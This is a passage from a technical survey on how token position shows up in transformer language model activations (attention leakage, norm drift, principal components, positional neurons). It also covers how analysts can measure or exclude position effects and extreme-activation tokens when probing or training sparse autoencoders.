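The causal mask provides another position signal, which Ruscio and colleagues trace to the softmax. Counting positions from 0, token i divides its attention among i + 1 tokens, so the softmax denominator has i + 1 terms. If all scores are equal, a token's attention to itself is 1/11 at position 10 and 1/101 at position 100, so the weight reveals the absolute position. If scores instead fall by 1 with each token of distance, the denominator is 1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + …, which quickly approaches 1.58. A token's attention to itself is then 1 at position 0, 0.73 at position 1 and 0.67 at position 2, and it hardly changes after position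 5. The signal therefore extends further in heads whose attention decays more slowly with distance.

To measure this leakage, Ruscio and colleagues fit two regressions to each head's attention. One has a free parameter for every distance i − j, so it captures everything that relative position can explain. The other adds i and j themselves. The leakage is the increase in explained variation:

ΔR² = R²(distance, i and j) − R²(distance alone)

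Averaged over heads, ΔR² is between 0.012 and 0.018 in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models tested. The highest value for a single head is 0.24, in Mistral. In Llama, the average is about the same for random tokens as for natural text.

Most of the leakage occurs at the start of the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, ΔR² is 0.296 for positions 0 to 4, 0.080 for positions 5 to 11, and 0.032 for positions 12 to 24. After the first 25 tokens, it is at most 0.016. Qwen and Mistral have similar profiles. These figures describe only attention patterns, and position means in the residual stream can still differ much later in a text.

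Ruscio and colleagues also estimated how much of the leakage comes from the causal mask. They removed the mask, so that every token's denominator has the same number of terms, and attributed whatever leakage remained to the residual stream. They did this in three ways, which give different shares for the mask:

| Model | All positions | Positions 0 to 4 | Average of per-layer shares |
|---|---|---|---|
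| Qwen-2.5-3B | 91% | 80% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 62% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 49% | 34% |

The first and last columns are hard to reconcile. In Mistral, the mask's share falls from about 50% in the first layer to about 10% in later ones, so an overall share of 88% is impossible if both columns come from the same measurements. Llama has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. The mask clearly dominates in Qwen, but its share in the other two models is uncertain. The method also assumes that removing the mask leaves the residual stream's contribution unchanged, although these models were never trained without one.

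The part of the leakage that comes from the residual stream has no single location. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the BOS token's embedding removed 40% of this part at the first five positions. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction that best predicts position lowered the total leakage by only 3%, while zeroing 52 randomly chosen heads lowered it by 17%.

Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, looked for position signals much later in the sequence. They repeated one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times in the input of Llama-4 Scout, a model that alternates rotary layers with layers that have no position encoding. They compared the activation of the last content token across the 64 copies. These activations became less similar with each layer. The model's ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same across copies, but their probabilities and order varied.

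Rotation alone can't explain these differences, although Huber and colleagues attribute them to rotary encoding. Distances within a block are the same in every copy, so if the copies couldn't attend to one another, exact arithmetic would give them identical activations in every rotary layer. The differences must come from attention to earlier copies, rounding, or some other part of the model. The experiment still shows that, at least for this one text and model, identical passages can have different activations at different places in a long input.

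### Position without any encoding

Because of the causal mask, a transformer can represent position even without a positional encoding. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* tested this on an untrained model with random vectors as input, so neither training nor word order could help. A small nonlinear probe predicted each token's position in a sequence of 512. Its average error was below the 128 positions expected from always guessing the middle, and was smaller in deeper models.

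The signal in this case is the falling variance of the attention output, which is proportional to 1/m at position m (counting from 1). It survives normalization because the residual stream adds the attention output to the token's own vector, whose variance is constant. With the paper's settings, the attention output accounts for 99.6% of the variance of the sum at position 1, half at position 236, and 32% at position 512. Normalization gives every sum the same length without changing these proportions. The proportions change more slowly later in the sequence, which makes late positions harder to tell apart.

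The paper also examined a trained model without position encoding. The variance in its lowest layer still followed the predicted curve closely, but the variance in higher layers departed from it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) argues that the similarity of nearby activations is a better signal of position.

Their explanation also starts from averaging. Suppose the activation at position i is the average of i independent vectors of equal length, and the activation at a later position j is the average of the same vectors plus j − i new ones. The cosine similarity between the two activations is then about √(i/j), which is 0.95 for positions 100 and 110 and 0.71 for positions 100 and 200. Neighbouring positions have similar activations because they average almost the same vectors.

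Zuo and colleagues scored how often a token is more similar to the nearer of two earlier tokens. A score of 0.5 means no order and 1 means perfect order. They used small six-layer models without positional encodings, trained on four tasks such as addition and reversing digits. Before training, the score was at least 0.97 in every layer. After training, it was between 0.76 and 0.85 in the last layer, depending on the task, while the same kind of score for activation norms ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. Probes trained on similarity also predicted position better than probes trained on norms in almost all layers.

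Norms, however, ordered the tokens better than similarity did in five of the six layers on the task of finding a digit's place in a string. All of these inputs were short, with at most 22 tokens. The results show that similarity can remain after the variance signal fades, but they don't show which of the two matters more in a large language model.

The decomposition into means can miss both the falling variance and the similarity between neighbouring positions. After the first attention block of an untrained model with random inputs, the average activation is zero at every position, so pos(t) is zero and both signals are in resid(c,t). An analyst could find that every position mean is zero and still get clusters that are just consecutive stretches of text.

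Trained models without encodings develop position means. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) continued training several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different encodings or none. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive position means. By the seventh layer, the position means of all tokens differed.

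In a version of the model without positional encodings, where each token could attend only to the nearest 512 tokens, another 512 positions acquired distinctive mean activations with each further layer. The position signal therefore starts at the first tokens and spreads along the text through attention.

Dong and colleagues then removed parts of what attention reads from the first four tokens. They compared the new average activations at positions after 256 with the original ones, using cosine similarity, and also recorded perplexity:

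| Removed from the first four tokens | No encoding: similarity, perplexity | Rotary: similarity, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00, 7.6 | 1.00, 6.1 |
| The part that depends on the text | 1.00, 8.2 | 1.00, 6.6 |
| The position mean | −0.18, over 1,000 | 0.17, over 1,000 |
| Everything | −0.16, over 1,000 | 0.84, 12.0 |

Removing the position means of tokens 4 to 256 instead had little effect, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.99. Without a positional encoding, later tokens depend on the first four for their position signal.

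The rotary result is harder to interpret because removing only the position mean did far more damage than removing everything. Attention sinks may explain this. The first token's value vector is normally very short. Subtracting its position mean leaves the overall average μ, which is probably longer, and heads would then add that vector to every later token. If so, the collapse comes from disrupting the sink, and the first four tokens matter much less for position in the rotary model.

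Most of the versions, including the one with full rotary attention, were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and their mean activations changed rapidly with position beyond that length. In longer texts, activations from later positions can therefore lie in a region that activations never occupied during training.

### Drift in norm and variance

Position means can trace a smooth curve without the norm drifting. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that the learned position vectors of three GPT-2 models vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions. They are also nearly orthogonal to the token embeddings, with a cosine of at most 0.15. The sum of a token embedding and a position vector therefore has a length of about √(‖token‖² + C²), where C is the nearly constant length of the position vector. Normalization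 divides by this length, so it scales a given token by about the same factor wherever the token occurs. Gibson argues that this helps the model keep content and position separate. The nearly constant length also means that norms at GPT-2's input carry little information about position, even though position dominates PC1 there.

Norms don't always decrease with position. In Zuo and colleagues' small trained models, the norms were sometimes no longer ordered by position, and in the last layer of one model they increased with it.

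Most of the evidence on larger and newer models is about variation between texts. Based on Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements, leaving out the start of the text would remove most of this drift in Llama and Qwen models, but not in Gemma.

### Neurons and heads that carry position

Some individual units respond mainly to position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for them in OPT, a family of older models with learned position vectors and 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. In OPT it outputs exactly zero unless it is active, so the researchers could count how often each neuron is active at each position. They then computed the mutual information between activity and position:

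I = (1/T) Σ_t [ f_t log(f_t / f) + (1 − f_t) log((1 − f_t) / (1 − f)) ]

Here f_t is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position t, f is the average of f_t over all positions, and T is 2,048. If position makes no difference, f_t equals f everywhere and I is zero. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if I was above 0.05.

This threshold misses some neurons whose activity depends only on position. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active at the first 20 positions and never afterwards scores 0.055 and passes, but one that is always active at the first 10 and never afterwards scores 0.031 and fails. The search therefore undercounts neurons that detect the very start of a text.

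In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons together cover all 2,048 positions. Each is active in certain ranges of positions, and these ranges are shifted from neuron to neuron. Models below 6.7 billion parameters have many neurons with such alternating ranges, but the larger ones have none. Their positional neurons follow broader patterns, such as staying off in one part of the text.

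Voita and colleagues also trained two 125-million-parameter models, one with position encoding and one without. Both developed positional neurons, but the alternating kind appeared only in the model with encoding, and only late in training. The positional neurons in the model without encoding mostly indicated whether a token came before or after some point. In newer models that use SiLU, neurons rarely output exactly zero, so an analyst can't directly apply the same on-or-off count.

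Attention heads can also carry position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicts each head's output from its average attention between pairs of vocabulary tokens. Token identity alone doesn't explain the behavior of heads that depart strongly from this prediction, and some of these heads track position.

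The directions that carry position can also change between layers. Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's activations after the first layer are nearly orthogonal to its input vectors, although the position means form a similar curve at both depths. Removing only the directions of GPT-2's learned position vectors may therefore leave much of the position signal in later layers.

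## Measuring position dependence and deciding whether to remove it

Position signals differ between models and between layers of the same model, so an analyst has to measure them in the activations under study. Norms and the first principal component mainly reveal extreme tokens, while per-position means and regressions also detect smoother signals. Further checks show whether position predicts the labels, and whether the pattern comes from the model or from the way people write.

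### Norms by position and layer

The first step is to run a few hundred varied texts through the model and compute the median and maximum activation norm at every position and layer. The median describes a typical token at that position, and the maximum shows whether any token there has an extreme norm, even if such tokens are rare.

| Median norm | Maximum norm | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| High at the first position, flat afterwards | Same shape as the median | Extreme activation on the first token only |
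| Flat after the first position | High at scattered positions | Extreme activations on delimiters or other tokens |
| Gradual rise or fall | Same shape as the median | Drift in norm |
| Flat | Flat | No trouble with norms, though smooth position directions may remain |

Pooling tokens from different positions before this step can give a misleading picture. Aparin and Gaintseva computed the coefficient of variation of the norm (its standard deviation divided by its mean) three quarters of the way through seven models. They did this for the last token of each prompt, for all prompt tokens together, and for the tokens the model generated. These are averages over ten text collections:

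| Model | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 479% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 365% | 6% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 221% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 150% | 9% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 140% | 8% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126% | 9% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 100% | 53% | 21% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, most of the pooled variation is a difference between positions, and the first token of each prompt could produce nearly all of it. If that token has norm r and the other T − 1 tokens have norm 1, the coefficient of variation is

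(r − 1)√(T − 1) / (r + T − 1).

For T = 128, this is about 139% at r = 19 and 480% at r = 96. These values are close to the pooled figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though 127 of the 128 tokens have the same norm.

In Gemma-2-9B-it, by contrast, norms vary by 53% even at the last prompt token, so dropping the first token won't make them uniform. Norms at generated tokens can also be unstable, as they are in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The amount of variation also depends on the text. In Gemma, it ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers at the last prompt token, so an analyst should measure norms on the texts they intend to study.

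### PC1 share with and without suspect tokens

The next step is to compute the PC1 share on all tokens, drop the tokens with suspicious norms, and recompute PC1 and its share on the remaining tokens. If the share falls sharply, as it does in Llama-3.1-8B without the first position, the dropped tokens were responsible for the original PC1. If it stays high, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, either other extreme tokens remain or one direction also dominates ordinary tokens.

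Comparing each token's PC1 coefficient (its coordinate along PC1) with its norm helps to interpret a share that stays high. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the two had a correlation above 0.999, both among first tokens and among all other tokens, so PC1 in that model almost entirely measures the activation's norm.

One layer isn't enough for this test. In Pythia-160M, the PC1 share is 5% at the embedding, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3 (counted from 0). It stays above 87% up to layer 8 and is down to 6% after the final normalization. An analyst who checked only the embedding and the final normalized output would miss the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan also ran the same texts through three untrained copies of the model, and the share never rose above about 5%. The copies had the same architecture and input, so training must have produced the dominant direction.

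### Position means and regressions

The decomposition into position, text and residual gives the share of variance due to position means. The analyst should compute this share with and without the first token, because a BOS vector that is the same in every text adds only to the position component. If its norm is 14 times that of the other tokens and texts are 128 tokens long, that vector alone could account for about 60% of the variance, so a large share on all tokens doesn't show that position matters beyond the first token.

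To judge whether a small share is real, the analyst can permute the position labels within each text several times and recompute the share each time. This doesn't require running the model again, since the activations stay the same. If the original share is no larger than the shares from the permuted labels, it is probably noise.

The share of activation variance explained by position indicates how much position will distort principal components, clusters and SAEs, because these methods weight directions by their variance. A probe, however, can use a direction with very little variance if the noise along it is small enough. For probes, the analyst therefore needs to know how well a regression can predict position from the activations.

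Delisle and Tan fitted linear regressions for the logarithm of token position on one set of Wikipedia articles and tested them on another, using middle-layer activations. The table gives R², the fraction of variation that the regression explains, for five of their eight models:

| Model | PC1 alone | Full activation | Activation without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
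| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

PC1 alone predicts position about as well as a detector of the first token would. In a text of about 76 tokens, the average length in the sample, a variable that is 1 on the first token and 0 elsewhere has an R² of 0.18. Most of the information about position is in other directions, so a probe can still use much of it after PC1 is removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, PC1 accounts for almost all of the variance, but the remaining directions still predict position with an R² of 0.74.

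A regression can recover many things from the residual stream, so a high R² for position doesn't make position special. The same activations predicted how often the current token occurs in a large sample of text, also on a logarithmic scale, with an R² of at least 0.91 in every model. The R² for position also depends on the scale of the target. A logarithm gives the step from position 1 to 2 as much weight as the step from 50 to 100, so an analyst who cares about late positions should predict the index itself or report the error separately for early and late tokens.

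### Position, length and the labels

To find out whether position also predicts the label, the analyst trains a position-only baseline, a predictor that gets only the token's position and the sequence length. The baseline should use the same training texts, test texts and scoring metric as the probe.

The baseline also needs to be flexible enough to capture non-monotonic relationships with position. Suppose all positive tokens are at positions 41 to 60 of 100-token texts and all negative tokens are elsewhere. Ranking tokens by position gives an AUROC of 0.5, because half of the negative tokens come before the positive ones and half come after. Yet distance from the middle separates the two classes perfectly, which a small decision tree would detect but a linear baseline would not.

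Labels can correlate with absolute position, as with titles, or relative position, as with conclusions. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how to report both. Its method uses the few tokens that score highest along a concept direction to decide whether a text contains that concept. To test whether position explained these scores, the paper plots where the top-scoring tokens occur, both by absolute position and as a fraction of the text's length.

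In two datasets, the top-scoring tokens were concentrated at early absolute positions but spread much more evenly across relative positions. Goldberg and colleagues attribute most of the concentration to differences in text length, which can easily produce this pattern. For example, if half of the texts have 20 tokens, half have 100, and 5% of the tokens at every position score highly, each of the first 20 positions will have twice as many top-scoring tokens as any later one. The check is a good model because it covers every dataset and includes the plots that look suspicious. Dividing each count by the number of tokens at that position would have made it stronger by directly separating length from position.

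### Shuffled and random tokens

Activations can vary with position because the model treats positions differently, or because texts tend to have different content at different places. To separate these causes, the analyst keeps any BOS token in place, changes the other tokens, reruns the model and repeats the measurements.

| Change to the input | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens within each text | The text's length and its tokens |
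| Exchange tokens between texts at the same position | Which tokens are common at each position |
| Replace the tokens with random ones from the vocabulary | The text's length |

A pattern that remains after all three changes comes from the model. If it remains only after the exchange between texts, it comes from the tokens that usually occur at each position, such as capitalized words at the start. If it appears only in natural text, it depends on the context, such as how an argument develops. In earlier tests, the curve of position means in BLOOM and the leakage of absolute position into Llama's attention both persisted on random tokens.

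Shuffled text is unlike the model's training text, so a pattern may change for reasons unrelated to position. Shuffling also moves delimiters, which can move their extreme activations too. The comparison with shuffled text is therefore better for showing that a pattern comes from the model than for measuring how much of it does. It can't show whether position predicts the labels, because that depends on the dataset.

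### Confounder, mechanism or accident of sampling

These measurements show how strong the position signal is, but whether to remove it depends on the question. Consider the difference between the average activations of positive and negative tokens, which many analysts use as a concept direction. Let m₁(p) and m₀(p) be the average activations of positive and negative tokens at position p, and let q₁(p) and q₀(p) be the shares of positive and negative tokens found there. The difference between the two averages is

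Σ_p q₁(p) [m₁(p) − m₀(p)] + Σ_p [q₁(p) − q₀(p)] m₀(p).

The first sum compares positive and negative tokens at the same position. The second exists only because the two classes occur at different positions.

Suppose that a coordinate of the activation averages 0 for early negative tokens and 1 for late negative tokens, and is 0.1 higher for positive tokens in both cases. If 80% of positive tokens but only 20% of negative tokens are late, the overall difference between the positive and negative averages is 0.7. Of this, 0.1 comes from the difference between positive and negative tokens at the same position, and 0.6 comes from positive tokens being late more often.

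**Position as a confounder.** If the question is whether the model represents a concept apart from where it occurs, only the 0.1 counts as evidence. Removing position strengthens the conclusion because whatever remains can't come from the position variable that the analyst removed, though it could still come from another one. For example, after the analyst removes the token index, a probe may still use the token's relative position or the length of the text.

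**Position as part of the mechanism.** If the question is how the model detects that a text is about to end, the 0.6 may be what the analyst is looking for. Removing it leaves only what the model represents beyond position. A score at chance after the correction would then mean that position accounts for the probe's success, not that the model has no representation of the ending.

**Position as an accident of sampling.** The analyst may have taken positive examples from the ends of documents and negative ones from the beginnings. Sampling both classes with the same distribution of positions makes q₁ equal to q₀, so the second sum disappears without any change to the activations. This is better than correcting for position afterward, which relies on a model of how position affects activations. If the two classes share no positions, m₀(p) is unknown at the positions of the positive tokens.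 A regression can estimate it there only by extrapolating, so the analyst needs new data.

Whether to remove position also depends on the probe's purpose. A detector that will run on texts with the same layout as its training texts can reasonably use position, because that improves its predictions. But its accuracy isn't evidence about what else the model represents, and the detector may fail when the layout changes.

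### Models compute with position

The case for keeping position is strongest where researchers have shown that a model uses it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and estimate whether the next word will fit. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

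The researchers then averaged the activations at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Although a linear regression predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, removing only the regression's direction could leave much of the curve in place.

Two interventions show that the model uses this representation. Setting the subspace to zero at one early layer had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. The second intervention, applied at the last two tokens and in three early layers, subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the change was made only within the six dimensions.

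Removing token position could destroy much of a model's representation of the number of characters so far in the current line. Suppose token lengths are independent, with a mean of 4 characters and a standard deviation of 2. Over the first 37 tokens, which fill a line of about 150 characters, the token index then explains 96% of the variance in the character count. Subtracting the average activation at each index would therefore remove most of the count. On later lines, the count restarts from zero while the index keeps rising, so an analyst can separate the two.

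T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the same representation in seven open models, using web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The best linear probe for the number of characters since the last line break had an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 in GPT-2. GPT-2 models also predicted line breaks poorly, with at most 20% correct. GPT-2's activations predict token position almost perfectly, so it evidently represents token position much better than position within a line.

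These results come from probes alone, and they show why a probe can't establish that a model uses a signal. The probe's R² is 0.74 in Pythia-160M and 0.72 in Pythia-410M, but the smaller model predicts 36% of line breaks correctly and the larger one 64%. The smaller model contains the information about equally well, so it either uses it much less or lacks some other part of the computation. Interventions like those of Gurnee and colleagues can distinguish these possibilities.

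Models may also count in units other than tokens and characters. In Neel Nanda's *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, a short write-up of an afternoon's experiments, GPT-2 Small processes a fixed introduction followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe on the activation at each word's last token predicts that word's place among the seven.

The label in this experiment depends heavily on position. With word lengths chosen uniformly, the best guess from the token index alone would be right about 55% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. Nanda doesn't report the probe's overall accuracy but shows its guesses separately for each token position. Among tokens at the same position, the guesses still favor the correct word, clearly for early words and weakly for later ones. Because this comparison holds token position fixed, it suggests that the model has a position code beyond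 the token index.

Nanda points out that part of the effect may have a simpler cause. A word's last token begins with a space only if the word is a single token. When words have fewer tokens, more of them fit before a given position, so the space alone is a clue to how many words have gone by. Nanda also didn't test whether the model uses the code. If the code is real, removing the token index would leave part of it in the activations, which is useful for studying how models track words but a problem for anyone who wants to remove position entirely.

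### Replacing a direction with its position mean

Delisle and Tan tested how much of what a model needs from PC1 is determined by position. At a middle layer of a running model, they set every token's PC1 coefficient to the overall average, which deletes all variation along PC1. In a second run, they set it to the average at that token's position. They measured the loss on next-token prediction, whose exponential is the perplexity. The last column gives the share of the damage from deletion that the position mean undoes:

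| Model | Unedited | PC1 deleted | Position mean | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 99% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | 4.198 | 4.054 | 65% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 | 74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 | 98% |
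| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 99% |

Deleting PC1 in Llama-3.1-8B raises perplexity from 13 to 100, while deleting a random direction has almost no effect. Replacing each token's PC1 value with the mean for its position brings perplexity back to 13, so only PC1's average at each position matters for next-token prediction in this model, not its variation around that average. This result mostly reflects the BOS token, whose position mean is its exact value. It shows that the model depends on the first token's extreme activation, but not that it uses PC1 to distinguish position 40 from position 50.

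In Qwen-2.5-7B, deleting PC1 raises perplexity from 13 to about 4,600, while replacing it with its mean at each position raises perplexity to 85. PC1 must therefore carry something that differs between texts at the same position. Extreme activations on tokens whose position varies are a likely explanation, because PC1's share of the variance in Qwen and the Pythia models stays high even without the first position.

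The replacement itself may cause some of the remaining damage. If 5% of texts have a PC1 coefficient of 1,000 at some position and the rest have a value near zero, the position mean is about 50, which is far too small for the extreme tokens and far too large for the ordinary ones. The gap between 4.437 and 2.578 may therefore reflect both lost information and an unwanted shift in ordinary tokens.

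The test also covers only one direction. In GPT-2, deleting the second principal component raises the loss by 0.29, and Delisle and Tan didn't try replacing it with its position mean. An analyst who plans to remove several directions should test each one, then all of them together.

Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 direction from the output of the second feed-forward block in Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the loss to 10.9. Restoring the original coefficient at layer 16 only lowered the loss to 10.8. The layers in between evidently depend on the extreme activation, so restoring it later doesn't correct their outputs.

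For copied activations, the replacement test helps an analyst choose what to subtract. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing all of PC1 discards little of the information about the text that the model uses for its predictions. In Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models, removing it may discard more. Subtracting only the position mean keeps the differences between texts, but it also keeps any extreme activations whose position varies, so the analyst has to handle those tokens separately.

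## Excluding tokens from the data

The simplest way to handle extreme activations is to leave out the affected tokens. They usually make up less than 1% of the data, so the analysis loses little. But a rule that removes all of them in one model can miss many in another, and an SAE trained without them can fail badly on text that includes them.

### Four rules

An analyst can choose which tokens to drop by position, type or norm:

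| Rule | What it removes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the first position | The BOS token, or the first word in models without one | Delimiters and any later BOS token |
| Drop all special tokens | BOS, end-of-text markers and padding | Delimiters, and the first word in models without BOS |
| Drop the first k tokens | Everything near the start, including ordinary tokens | Delimiters later in the text |
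| Drop tokens whose norm exceeds a multiple of the median | Any token with a very large norm at that layer | Tokens just below the cutoff |

None of these rules removes the smooth position signals in the remaining tokens.

Dropping the first k tokens usually removes the most data, and short texts lose the largest share. With k = 10, a 20-token text loses half its tokens and a 200-token text loses 5%. If one class has shorter texts than the other, the rule changes the balance between the classes.

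Only the norm rule limits the share of the total squared norm that a remaining token can hold. In a 128-token text where one token is exactly at the cutoff and the others have the median norm, that token holds 16% of the total if the cutoff is 5 times the median, 44% if it is 10 times, and 76% if it is 20 times. A cutoff of 20 times the median would keep the first token in Llama-3.2-3B, whose norm is about 14 times the typical norm.

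Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used a different norm rule. Before estimating how many dimensions activations occupy, they excluded activations whose norms were more than five standard deviations from the mean. The weakness of this rule is that extreme tokens increase the standard deviation. Suppose one token in a text of T has norm r and the others have norm 1. The mean norm is (r + T − 1)/T and the standard deviation is (r − 1)√(T − 1)/T, so the extreme token is

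√(T − 1)

standard deviations above the mean, however large r is. For T = 128 this is 11.3, and the rule removes the token. For T = 20 it is 4.4, and the rule keeps the token even if r is 1,000. More generally, the rule fails once one token in 26 is extreme, whereas the median hardly changes until nearly half of them are. Wang and colleagues describe outliers as extremely rare in their 10 million activations, so the rule probably worked for them, but it would be a poor choice for a set of short prompts.

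Analysts should also compute norms before subtracting the overall mean. Suppose 2% of tokens have norm 200 in one shared direction, and the rest have norm 1 and average to zero. The overall mean then has length 4. Subtracting it raises an ordinary token's norm to about √(1 + 16), or 4.1. A cutoff of 10 times the median therefore rises from 10 to 41, and would no longer exclude a token whose original norm was 30.

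### Which rules work in which models

Delisle and Tan tested the first two rules on up to 128 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut off at 128 tokens. They refitted PC1 after each exclusion and measured its share of the variance. For Llama and Gemma, they also ran the model without the BOS token that the tokenizer normally adds:

| Model | BOS in input | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
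|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | No | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position is enough in GPT-2, and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual BOS token. In Qwen and the Pythia models, it removes a sizeable part of the variance along PC1 but barely changes PC1's share of the total variance. In Qwen, the variance along PC1 is about 770 times all other variance before the exclusion and about 310 times afterward. The first tokens therefore supplied roughly 60% of the variance along PC1, and the remaining 40% still far exceeded all other variance. Removing most of the extreme tokens may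 thus bring little improvement until the last few are gone.

When Llama runs without BOS, the first word develops the extreme activation instead. Dropping that word only lowers the PC1 share to 91.3%, although it should work as well as dropping BOS. By the same calculation as for Qwen, later tokens supply about 19% of the variance along PC1. About 30 extreme tokens across the 128 passages would account for this if their norms equaled those of the first words.

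Section headings are a likely source. In WikiText they begin with repeated equals signs, such as two for a main section. Without BOS, a passage that opens with one of these headings starts with two copies of the same token, which have identical activations in a rotary model, so the second equals sign is as extreme as the first. This could also explain part of the result for Pythia and Qwen, but probably not all of it, because later tokens supply a larger share of the variance in those models than in Llama. It could not explain the result for GPT-2, which has learned position vectors.

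In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first position barely lowers the share, while dropping special tokens lowers it to 14.9%. BOS, rather than the other special tokens, must be responsible for the extreme activations, because the share was only 8.8% when BOS was left out and every remaining token was included.

The first rule probably missed it because of padding. Software adds padding tokens to shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. If the padding comes before the text, the first position in the array is padding and BOS comes later. The token counts imply that 50 of the 128 passages reached the limit of 128 tokens and 78 were shorter. If the shorter passages were padded this way, dropping the first array position would remove BOS from only the 50 long passages, and the share should fall from 76.5% to about 66.5%, close to the reported 66.7%. Delisle and Tan also ran the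 test with a limit of 512 tokens, which none of the passages reached, and the share was 70.79% both before and after the exclusion.

This mistake is easy to make with any batch of texts. The analyst should use the attention mask, which marks the real tokens, to find where each text starts.

A fixed rule based on position or type removes certain tokens, but tokens with extreme activations may remain, depending on the model, the tokenizer settings and the texts. A norm rule can limit the norms of the remaining activations at the layer where the analyst applies it.

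### Keeping excluded tokens in the model's input

An analysis should exclude tokens after the model has processed the complete text. Removing BOS from the input instead changes the activations of the remaining tokens.

The effect of removing BOS depends on the model. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model trained with BOS always in first place lost its attention sink and much of its performance without it. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports a milder effect in Llama models, where removing BOS affected only the shallowest layers and the sink then formed again at the first position. The PC1 shares fit both reports, since Llama-3.1-8B develops extreme activations without BOS, while Gemma-2-2B apparently doesn't.

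When Gemma runs without BOS, PC1 is unremarkable even with no tokens excluded. But if Gemma depends on BOS as the model in the first experiment did, these clean activations come from a model that is working poorly. An analyst who wants to know how Gemma normally processes text should keep BOS in the input and drop its activation afterward.

### What published projects do

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*. They trained the SAEs on every token except BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens, and excluded the same tokens when evaluating reconstruction. For SAEs trained on a chat model, they put the chat format's user prefix before each document and excluded the whole prefix too, because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

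The SAEs' errors still depended on position after these exclusions. For the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction error against position, again without special tokens. The error was close to zero at the start of the text and rose quickly over the first few tokens. In SAEs trained on the residual stream, it then rose more slowly before levelling off. In SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Comparing errors between texts of different lengths would therefore still mix the effects of position and content.

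Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on seven Qwen models for *Qwen-Scope* and filtered out activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable. They report that these outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token. They don't give the cutoff, so a user can't tell which tokens the SAEs learned to reconstruct.

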